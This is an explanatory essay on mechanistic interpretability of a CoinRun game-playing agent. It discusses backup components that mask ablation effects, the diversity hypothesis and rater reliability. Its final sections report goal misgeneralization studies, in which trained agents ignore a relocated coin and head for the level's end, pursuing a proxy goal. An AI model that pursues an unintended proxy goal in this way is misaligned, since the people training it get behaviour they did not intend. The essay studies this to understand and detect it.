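In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this. A completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the researcher knows only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads (units that move information between words) that supply the name. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing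 all three heads lowers that lead by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as you would expect from adding up the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much removing each component affects the intact model, then measuring it again with the main components already removed, and finding the largest increases. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It no longer found the backups when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so it was detecting more than a general weakening of the model.

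Adapting this to CoinRun would be easy. Suppose switching off another channel raises buzzsaw deaths from 0.37% to 0.50% in the original network, but from 12.76% to 25% in the edited one. The channel's effect would have grown from 0.13 to 12.24 percentage points, so it would probably be a backup. Testing all 31 other channels in both networks, on 10,000 levels each time, would take 620,000 levels, compared with the roughly 20 million the agent played in training.

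### Does the network repair itself?

Language model researchers often call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for an unrelated prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's leading answer. They did this for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts.

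After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some of the last layers, which normally push the leading answer down, did so less. Together, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss when the removed layer was near the middle of the model. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, but this model had trained without it. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

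Compensation also occurs in networks that process images. When Kousar and Zia removed every block of one type from MambaVision, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the total from removing each block on its own.

"Self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage, which may be the wrong picture. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were already at work. They had language models judge statements true or false, found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the answer, and changed the strength of those neurons' signal in steps. Let λ be the strength, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. Within that range, another component's contribution to the correct answer was roughly a straight line:

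E(λ) = own + γλ

A made-up component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, so it works against the answer. With the main signal gone, it contributes +1 and looks like a backup that has switched on, even though own and γ haven't changed. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. These results come from one true-or-false task, with a brief check on GPT-2's name-finding heads, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether they extend to other tasks.

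They also object that setting a component to zero removes an uncontrolled amount of signal, because zero may be far from its normal outputs. This is less of a worry in CoinRun. The buzzsaw channel presumably outputs values close to zero wherever there is no buzzsaw, so zeroing it gives layer 3a a fairly ordinary input.

The edit changed weights in layer 3a, which comes after layer 2b, so on any given frame the other 31 channels of 2b respond exactly as they did in the original CoinRun network. Any information they contain about buzzsaws was there before the edit, and any repair could only come from layers 3a and above using that information differently.

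The language-model results also don't transfer directly, because language models keep a running total that the CoinRun network lacks. Each layer adds its output to this total, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers partly cancel the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families, even in intact models.

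### Used, or all that is used?

Removing a channel made the agent die more often, which shows that the agent uses that channel. But the death rate stayed well below the rate with invisible buzzsaws, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses only that channel.

Removing the channel also can't show whether it is enough on its own. In the network with the maximum, removing *a* lowers *F* by only 0.1, although *a* alone can produce the full warning. Barez and colleagues therefore treat necessity (the behaviour suffers without the component) and sufficiency (the component can produce the behaviour while everything else is neutral) as separate tests.

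To test whether the buzzsaw channel alone is enough for the agent to avoid buzzsaws, a researcher could use the version of the game where they are invisible. For every frame, the researcher would also draw the same scene with visible buzzsaws, run the lower layers on it, and copy only the buzzsaw channel into the network that is playing. If deaths fell from 32% to around 0.4%, the channel would carry all the information about buzzsaws that the agent needs, even though removing it only partly blinds the agent. If deaths fell only to 20%, the agent would be relying heavily on the other detectors in ordinary play.

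Partial results like the 39% are common. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The CoinRun figure measures something different, so its lower value doesn't show that the study did worse.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this kind of research into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If a test fails, either the descriptions or the choice of parts may be at fault. For buzzsaws, the description seems accurate but incomplete, because removing the channel led mainly to buzzsaw deaths. The choice of parts is more likely at fault, since a single channel was too small to contain all of the network's information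 about buzzsaws. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that neurons, attention heads and layers are often not the natural parts of a network.

Hilton and colleagues present the edits as a quantitative validation of their analysis, arguing that only the analysis made them possible. The edits do validate the two labels, but they are much weaker evidence for the attribution maps, since someone who had only looked at the dataset examples for layer 2b could have picked the same buzzsaw channel. The researchers don't report how the edits changed the value function. If the maps correctly showed that buzzsaws lower the value estimate, the edited network should have given higher estimates near them.

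### The missing coin edit

Both edits concerned hazards. Hilton and colleagues never removed the coin direction, although it was one of the four that mattered most to the forecast, so they did not test whether the agent needs to recognise the coin to reach it.

Such an edit would have been harder to interpret than the other two. The coin channel also responds to the square that shows the agent's horizontal speed, so removing the channel would remove both signals. If the agent then mistimed its jumps, the cause might be the loss of speed information. To remove only the coin signal, a researcher would have to silence the channel only in the right half of the screen, where coins appear. Changing layer 3a's weights can't do that, but setting the channel's activations there to zero while the agent plays would work. Other channels might still detect the coin, though, just as other channels still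 detected buzzsaws.

Testing the agent with invisible coins would have avoided both problems, and the researchers had already made buzzsaws invisible. If the agent had still completed about 99.5% of levels, that would have shown that it doesn't need to see the coin when the coin is in its usual place. If it had often stopped short or turned back, that would have shown that its moves depend on seeing the coin.

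## Does varied training make a network easier to interpret?

The agent in the previous sections trained on roughly 20 million different levels. Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on small, fixed sets of levels and found hardly any features they could understand. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent can meet in training; in CoinRun, it is the levels the generator might produce.

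If true, the hypothesis would be good news for interpretability research, because it predicts that networks become easier to understand, not harder, as people train them on broader tasks. But Hilton and colleagues call it "highly unproven", and their evidence comes from a single game.

### Why variety might matter

"If and only if" combines two claims, and Hilton and colleagues argue for each separately.

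The "only if" claim is that interpretable features don't arise without varied training. Hilton and colleagues expect people to understand a feature only if it is fairly general, such as "buzzsaw" as opposed to "the third buzzsaw in level 57". Training that isn't varied doesn't favour general features, because memorising works just as well. An agent that always plays the same 100 levels can learn to jump whenever a certain piece of scenery appears, without losing any reward.

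The "if" claim is that varied training produces interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues don't expect this to hold strictly, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task. If every level had a different sky colour, the agent would still have no use for a sky-colour detector. But they expect it to hold very often, because they think a lack of variety is usually what stops networks from generalising.

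The step from "general" to "interpretable" seems the weakest part of the "if" argument. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and carry. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. So a network can solve a task by a method that works in general but is hard to recognise. CoinRun may be a favourable case, because its designers drew the coins and buzzsaws for people to recognise.

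### Layouts vary, but sprites and rules don't

A feature's level of abstraction is roughly how far it is from the raw pixels. A patch of yellow is at a low level, a coin is higher, and "an enemy is about to block the landing spot" is higher still. Hilton and colleagues don't define the term precisely and list doing so as an open problem. The table shows how they apply it to CoinRun.

| Level of abstraction | What varies between levels | What they found in the network |
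| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual patterns | Very little: the game has only a handful | Mostly memorised arrangements of colour |
| Objects and their positions | The layout, which is new in every level | Interpretable detectors in layer 2b |
| Rules of the game | Nothing | Mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher |

The generator varies the layout of objects, and the features that Hilton and colleagues could interpret detect objects. That fits the hypothesis, but three rows from one game are weak evidence, and the interpretable features might be in layer 2b for other reasons. Each position in that layer depends on a patch of the frame about the size of an object and its surroundings, so object detectors might have formed there whatever the generator varied.

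The tools may also be better at showing features that represent objects. A patch cut from a frame can show a coin, but it can't easily show a relationship between objects or an event the agent anticipates. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that such features might need an entirely different approach. Some of the apparent mixtures in the later layers could be sensible features that dataset examples can't display.

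Varying the game's rules between levels would help distinguish between these explanations. Each level could have its own gravity, for instance, with its strength shown in every frame because the agent has no memory. Under the diversity hypothesis, this should make the later layers easier to interpret, whereas they should look as jumbled as before if the difficulty comes from the size of the patches or the choice of tools.

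### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each of seven set sizes. For each agent, they built their usual interface and used it to identify eight features. Two researchers, who were not shown the number of levels, then independently scored each feature on how consistently it focused on the same objects and whether its attribution to the value function made sense.

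The table compares these scores with how well the agents played levels they had never seen. The completion rates are averages over the two agents, and the interpretability figures are averages of four scores, one from each researcher for each agent.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable (average) | Lowest and highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
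| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96.25% |

All 14 agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so failure to learn doesn't explain the low scores. The 100-level agents had the highest completion rates, at 99.96% and 99.97%.

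They seem to have done it by memorising the levels. In a game played by an agent trained on 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly, as it would if only the discount were changing it, which suggests that the network had learned how many steps were left. The features it used for this focused on background objects. An agent that has memorised a level can use those objects to work out exactly how far along it is, but they are useless in a new level.

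Average interpretability shows no clear change up to 1,000 training levels, rises steeply until about 30,000, and then stays flat. The hypothesis requires training to be "diverse enough", which in this experiment seems to mean around 10,000 levels. It gives no way to predict this number in advance, and Hilton and colleagues ask whether anyone could find a way to do so.

Even when the agent was trained on 100,000 levels, the researchers judged about a sixth of the features hard to interpret. They judged only the eight features that the interface had picked out, in a layer with 32 channels. Hilton and colleagues wonder whether the hard-to-interpret features typical of narrow training remain alongside the interpretable ones when training is varied. If they do, current methods could miss important parts of a network that seems easy to understand.

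### How much can the scores be trusted?

The two researchers' scores differed by an average of 17 percentage points across the 14 agents. They gave one 100-level agent scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. With eight features, those scores equal 4.2 and 0.7 features, so the researchers must have given partial credit. Without the 52.5% score, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and the apparent drop between 100 and 300 levels would disappear.

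Both researchers saw the same overall trend, though. Their scores correlate at 0.83, and every score for an agent trained on at least 10,000 levels is higher than every score for an agent trained on fewer. Random disagreement is very unlikely to produce this pattern, but a bias they shared could.

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be biased because the blinding was imperfect. A researcher could guess from a smooth graph of the value function that the agent had trained on few levels, and might then expect its features to make no sense. The team also found the scoring tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. The scores were also subjective, and the team concludes that the results are "primarily illustrative".

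Stopping early is probably the least serious of these problems. It can exaggerate a small difference, but it is very unlikely to produce a rise from 14% to 84% when there is no real difference. The imperfect blinding is more worrying because it could have affected every score.

The scoring rule has another problem, which more careful blinding wouldn't fix. The rule counted attribution to background objects against a feature because these objects "should not be relevant", but they are relevant to an agent that has memorised its levels. A feature might respond to one particular hill, 40 steps before the coin, and raise the forecast. Anyone could describe this feature and predict when it will respond, yet it would score badly. The score therefore partly measured whether the agent relied on the same things a person would, so an agent that had memorised scenery was bound to do poorly.

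The clicking task that Colin and colleagues used on image networks would avoid this, because a predictable feature scores well whether or not detecting it makes sense.

### Is it variety or generalization?

The agents trained on more levels saw more variety, but they were also better at unseen levels. Hilton and colleagues think that variety leads to generalization, which in turn leads to interpretable features. The experiment can't show whether interpretable features require variety or whether anything that improved generalization would also produce them.

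Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed about 90% of unseen levels, but the researchers judged only about a third of their features interpretable. This suggests that generalizing well isn't enough to make a network's features interpretable.

But a 90% completion rate can make the agents look better than they were. The 3,000-level agents failed about 10% of unseen levels and less than 0.5% of the levels they trained on, a 22-fold difference, so they must still have relied a lot on memory. Failures on unseen levels fell from 26% at 1,000 levels to 10% at 3,000 and 2.5% at 10,000. Interpretability had its largest rise over the same range, from 14% to 35% and then 68%. With two agents per setting and such noisy scores, it is hard to say whether generalization or interpretability improved first.

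A better test would compare agents that trained on the same levels but differ in how well they generalise. Cobbe and colleagues found that more randomness in the agent's moves during training improves performance on new levels. One could train two groups of agents on the same 1,000 levels, with extra randomness for one group. If that group generalised better and had more interpretable features, a larger set of levels wouldn't be necessary to make features more interpretable.

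The evidence linking variety to general features is stronger than the evidence linking general features to interpretability. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data in which the right features were known, so the researchers could check whether a learning method selected them. They changed one factor at a time and repeated each test with ten random seeds. Increasing their measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 raised selection accuracy from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%, and a much higher signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

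These gains aren't directly comparable in size, since accuracy that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points. The results show that diversity and the amount of data can be separate bottlenecks, but not that a person would find the selected features easy to understand.

### When extra variety didn't help

Hilton and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. They made the game more visually varied by retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites, but gradient-based visualization still failed. They suggest two ways the hypothesis might need refining.

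A lack of variety at a low level may make features harder to interpret at every level. Gradient-based visualization works back through the early layers to reach the pixels, so peculiarities in those layers could spoil the image for a coin detector in a later layer. That possibility doesn't fit well with a hypothesis that treats each level of abstraction separately. Whether a feature is "interpretable" also depends on the method, since the same coin detector was easy to understand from dataset examples.

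The other is that variety may matter only to the extent that the task requires the network to handle it. This is reasonable, since simple pixel shortcuts may still work with random sprites, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Whenever extra variety fails to help, a defender can reply that the task didn't require it. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how much variety the task requires before they look at the features.

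Hilton and colleagues also don't report whether dataset examples for the early layers became easier to understand in the experiment with random sprites, which would have been a more direct test. The hypothesis predicts that the examples would become easier to understand, provided the new sprites required more general vision.

### Too many features for too few channels

The narrowly trained agents might also have contained sensible features that the interface couldn't separate. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

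Here is how two channels could represent three objects.

| Object | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin | 1 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 |
| Enemy | 1 | 1 |

The top patches for channel 1 would show both coins and enemies, and those for channel 2 would show buzzsaws and enemies. Both channels would seem hard to interpret, but the layers above could still distinguish the three objects. The only ambiguous case would be a coin and a buzzsaw at the same position, which doesn't matter if it never happens. NMF wouldn't solve the problem, because two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reproduce this table perfectly.

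Superposition might be worse in agents trained on few levels. An agent that plays by general rules needs detectors for perhaps a dozen kinds of object, but one that has memorised 100 levels may need to recognise several landmarks in each, or hundreds in all. Layer 2b has only 32 channels. If so, varied training makes channels easier to interpret by reducing the number of things worth detecting, and a much wider layer might also make them easier to interpret in an agent trained on only 100 levels.

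Features hidden in superposition can't be the whole explanation, because the 100-level agents also played badly on new levels. They failed 37% of new levels, slightly more than the 32% that the fully trained agent failed when the buzzsaws were invisible. If the 100-level agents did have good buzzsaw detectors in superposition, those detectors apparently didn't help much outside the levels they were trained on.

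Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Their list had ten times as many directions as there were neurons, and the autoencoder could use 38 of them for each image patch. Repeating the CoinRun comparison with sparse autoencoders would show how much of the difference between agents comes from how features are packed into channels.

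Network size could matter for the same reason, but Hilton and colleagues varied the number of levels for only one network design. They speculate that a big enough network might develop interpretable features even without variety, through double descent, where errors on new data first rise as networks get larger and then fall again. Neel Nanda remarks in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* that small image models have generally been harder to interpret than larger ones, while small language models have been easier. He tentatively suggests that small models might have more superposition.

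### Broader training on photographs

A comparison of image networks by Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't support a simple rule that broader training makes features easier to interpret. For two network designs, they compared a version trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with a version trained on 400 million captioned images using a method called CLIP. People trying to predict which photograph would excite a unit did no better with the versions trained on 400 million images. They also did no better with larger networks, although the nine networks in the study ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters.

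This doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis. ImageNet may already be varied enough that adding more images makes no difference, just as going from 30,000 to 100,000 CoinRun levels made none. A fairer test would be to train networks on much narrower collections of photographs. CLIP also changes the task, since it learns to match images with captions instead of assigning them to categories.

In the two CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than units in earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the ImageNet versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large collections may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. The diversity hypothesis could explain the improvement in later layers, since captions might require more varied abstract features, but it doesn't explain why early layers would get worse.

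Colin and colleagues' results are less favourable to the hypothesis. They compared four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks usually trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, with a network of similar size trained with category labels. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, the network trained with labels scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. They found no link between interpretability and the networks' performance on other tasks.

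How concentrated a feature's response is within an image did predict interpretability. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2. So what a network is trained to do can matter as well as how varied its data are. However, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship between concentration and interpretability among single units and found no reliable one.

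Training settings may matter too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that adjusting dropout or encouraging fewer units to be active at once can make networks easier to interpret. It also finds large differences between commonly used networks, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found hardly any. The two studies measured different things. SemanticLens calculates its scores from the images that activate a unit, and those scores agreed well with human judgements in separate user studies.

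### Later work on game-playing agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment that varied the number of training levels, in CoinRun or any other game. OpenAI released the agents trained on fewer levels, so a new group of raters could score them without anyone having to train new agents. Three later projects address related questions, but none compares the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels.

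The LessWrong post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game, using a five-layer convolutional network modelled on Hilton and colleagues' design. The network learned to play well when trained on unlimited levels, but not when trained on the more usual 200 to 500 fixed levels. This suggests that a small network may need varied levels to learn some games. Experiments should therefore change network size and level variety separately, since a small network's features may be unreadable only because it failed to learn the game.

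Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five CoinRun agents that used different learning methods. Some received an extra curiosity reward for reaching frames that were unfamiliar or hard to predict. All five trained for a million steps, about a two-thousandth of the training that Hilton and colleagues' main agent had. They also all trained on ten levels, so the comparison can't show how the variety of levels affects interpretability.

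Pandev's study could still provide a counterexample to the "only if" claim, which predicts few interpretable features after training on ten levels. Pandev reports that the heatmaps for one curious agent gradually settled on platform edges and collectible objects, while those for an agent trained with DQN stayed diffuse. But a heatmap on a platform edge doesn't show whether the network detects platform edges in general or only a few it has memorised. Testing the agents on unseen levels would help distinguish these possibilities, but Pandev reports no such test.

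Pandev also scored how neatly each agent's frames fell into clusters. The curious agent scored highest, with 0.46 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and DQN scored lowest, with 0.28. To get these scores, Pandev trained a separate network to compress the frames each agent had collected, then looked for clusters in the compressed versions. The scores therefore describe what the agents saw rather than their own activations, and an agent that explores differently could get a different score regardless of its features.

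Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, used the agents' own activations. They trained agents on the full range of levels in four Procgen games, including CoinRun, and added a module that maps each frame's activations to a point on a plane and assigns the point to one of eight clusters. Fifteen people watched clips from Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja, grouped by cluster, and rated how much they agreed that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

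Clusters such as "walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one" are more abstract than objects. Hilton and colleagues had found features at that level hard to decipher, so with suitable tools, more may be understandable at that level than they thought. But Zhang and colleagues trained the agents with the module, which encourages the activations to form tight groups. When they plotted the activations of an ordinary CoinRun agent, they saw no clear clusters. The interpretable structure may therefore come more from the module than from varied levels.

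Zhang and colleagues compared trained agents with untrained ones to show that the clusters reflect meaning and not just similar pixels. In Ninja, the average pixel distance between a frame and the average image of its cluster rose from 88 to 142 with training, so the trained network grouped frames that looked less alike. A comparison with an agent trained on 100 levels would have tested the diversity hypothesis better, because it would have shown whether learning to play is enough to produce such clusters or whether the levels have to vary.

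Their Ninja results also show that people can agree on a misleading description. In this game, the agent travels right and scores by touching a mushroom at the far end. One cluster was described as the agent moving towards the right edge and touching the mushroom, and raters gave Ninja's descriptions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for matching the clips. On closer inspection, Zhang and colleagues found that whether a frame belonged to this cluster depended on the wall at the right-hand end, not the mushroom. In one episode, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in view, and every frame stayed in the cluster.

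## Was the agent pursuing the coin?

CoinRun has the same ambiguity as Ninja, because its coin always lies next to the wall at the end of the level. In the maps by Hilton and colleagues, the coin direction usually raised the value function, which looks like evidence that the agent was trying to reach the coin. But when Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and James Le put the coin elsewhere in the level in 2021, their CoinRun agents ran past it to the right-hand end.

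### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the full set of experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained their own agents with PPO on the Procgen version of the game, using the IMPALA network without its memory. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach.

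The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the end of the test levels. They generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes ran or jumped into it on the way. This behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

Reaching the end without the coin doesn't finish a level, so an agent that has missed the coin stays there. In *CoinRun*, a paper on the same problem, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show an agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

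Koch, Langosco and the others also ran OpenAI's published network in their modified game. They report in a footnote that it behaved like their own agents, but give no numbers. This test matters because OpenAI's agent had ten times as much training, on unlimited levels, and might have learned something different.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a changed environment but gets little reward, because it acts as if it were optimising a different reward. If the agent had got stuck or jumped into lava, they would have called that a capability failure.

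They also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent took. One is that the agent was heading for some goal R. The other is that it was a "device", following a fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over all the goals or rules it allows:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

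The researchers tested this definition in a simple grid world. For paths that led to where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which makes the goal explanation millions of times more likely. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The sums are too hard to compute for a game like CoinRun, so diagnosing an agent there depends on watching it and running further tests.

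"Goal" in this sense describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues, who replicated the CoinRun result at DeepMind, say in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that their definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of its goal.

### How many coins would an agent hit by accident?

Some of the moved coins lie directly in the agent's way, so an agent that ignores coins still collects quite a few. To measure how many, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents reached the end without the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it were invisible, even when the coin had never moved in training.

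The visible coin therefore seems to have made some difference, perhaps by attracting the agents slightly. But the researchers counted a level as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reached the end, so the rate would also fall if a coin in an unfamiliar place made agents die or get stuck more often.

Shah and colleagues found even less sign of attraction to the coin. Their original agent, trained with the coin at the end of the level, earned almost the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or invisible. They averaged over ten training runs, testing each on 1,000 episodes.

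Unlike Langosco's team, they trained with V-MPO rather than PPO and used a network with memory. They also used about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as in the earlier study. The failure persisted, so it doesn't depend on PPO or on the lack of memory.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and pressing down-right collected it in 55.50%.

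With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it needn't come from any interest in the coin. The researchers suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The crude policy is a less useful baseline than an invisible coin because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in whether it reacts to coins. (The researchers note that their scores are quite different from those in the 2022 paper, and that one of its authors confirmed that the two teams used different baselines.)

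### A little variety in the right place

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some percentage of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages helped more. One reader of the 2021 version of the graph estimated the drop at about a factor of three and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose.

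Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear during training. When that range was the rightmost 20% of the level, their agents learned to collect the coin anywhere in the level.

Part of the reason 2% is enough could be that the agent spends many steps in a level when it misses the coin. Suppose it misses the coin in half of the randomised levels and then stands at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, while every other level takes 100 steps. The missed levels would be 1% of the total but supply about 9% of the training steps. Nobody seems to have checked whether this matters.

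Moving the coin a short way from the end of the level also creates a situation that never occurs in ordinary training, in which the agent can overshoot the coin, see it on the left of the screen, and turn back to earn the reward.

These results fit Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis, in which the kind of variety matters. The agents didn't learn to go for the coin from a hundred million layouts, but they did when its position varied slightly during training. However, the experiments measured behaviour, and the hypothesis is about interpretability. A more direct test would compare the coin detectors of agents trained with and without moved coins.

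Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without giving the agent any rewards in the modified levels. They used their own method, ACE, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent explores 50 modified levels and saves what it sees in the first 50 steps.
2. ACE compares these images with the training data and proposes two possible reward functions. In this case they amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
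3. A person looks at an example image for each and picks the intended one.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps, using ACE's own estimate of that reward.

The agent then collected 71.70% of the coins. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result, and the paper doesn't include the score a perfect coin-seeker would get on these levels.

Still, the extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, which suggests the agent already had most of the skills it needed. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. They count a network as capable of a task if it can learn the task with a little tuning.

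### The critic preferred the wall, and the policy went through it

An agent that ignores the coin could still be trying to reach the final wall, or it could just be moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between these possibilities, one on the value function (the critic) and one on the policy (the actor).

The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. That average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

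A critic forecasts the reward the agent will actually get, so if the agent tends to run past coins, even an accurate critic shouldn't raise its forecast much when one comes into view. But an accurate critic should lower its forecast when the agent is at the end of the level and there is no coin. This critic didn't, so it had evidently learned to treat the end of the level as a sign of reward.

To test the policy, the researchers made the final wall permeable. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back if it accidentally went through. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%.

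In a typical run, the critic's forecast peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall. The policy then moved the character away from that spot. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to favour the wall and the policy had learned to move right.

The policy could diverge from the critic, even though the critic's forecasts help to train it, because those forecasts can correct the policy only in situations that the agent encounters. In training, the agent never got past the final wall. Up to that point, moving right also meant approaching the wall, so no move ever produced a drop in the forecast that would have taught the policy to stop.

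There is strong evidence that the policy wasn't trying to stay at the wall, but it is less clear that "move right" describes what it had learned well. In training, an agent at the final wall would always have been on its left side, so the rule "keep pressing right when there is a tall wall ahead" would also have taken it through. On the far side, the frames were unlike any in the network's training, so its moves there may not be good evidence of a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain the agents' behaviour, but argue that showing one plausible substitute goal is enough for their purposes.

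They also point out that differences between the two outputs could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. So even a perfect explanation of the critic, including how it uses the coin, wouldn't be enough to establish that the agent goes to the coin.

### The study's own tools on the moved coin

In 2021, Koch, Langosco and their colleagues also tried to explain the failure with OpenAI's interface. They started from an ordinary frame in which the coin had positive attribution to the value function. When they ran the same analysis on levels with moved coins, they found that the coin generally no longer had positive attribution.

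The researchers also repeated the search for directions using frames from the modified levels. The original analysis had produced one direction that clearly detected coins. The new one produced several whose top examples contained many coins, but some mixed coins with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was apparently sensitive to the coin in some way they couldn't identify.

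The researchers found it more informative to follow the value estimate through a whole level. In the run they published, the estimate might have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the wall at the right-hand end of the level came into view.

Hilton replied in a comment. He agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several concerns about the analysis of the network.

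The first was that the modified game was based on the Procgen version, but the network had trained on the original. The frames lacked the grey velocity squares and had the coin in an unusual place, so they differed more from the training frames than the team may have realised. This could have affected the coin direction in particular, because it also responds to one of those squares. OpenAI had released networks for both versions, so anyone could repeat the analysis with a matching network.

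The mismatch can't explain the behaviour itself, because Langosco's team trained its own agents on the Procgen version and those agents also ran past the coin.

Hilton's second concern was that the team had used the modified levels both to choose the directions and to calculate their attributions. NMF picks the directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin's attribution had only weakened, NMF might have left it out, making it seem to have vanished. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the modified ones. He added that the coins in the new examples might not mean much, because the strongest examples can overstate one object, as they did for the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction.

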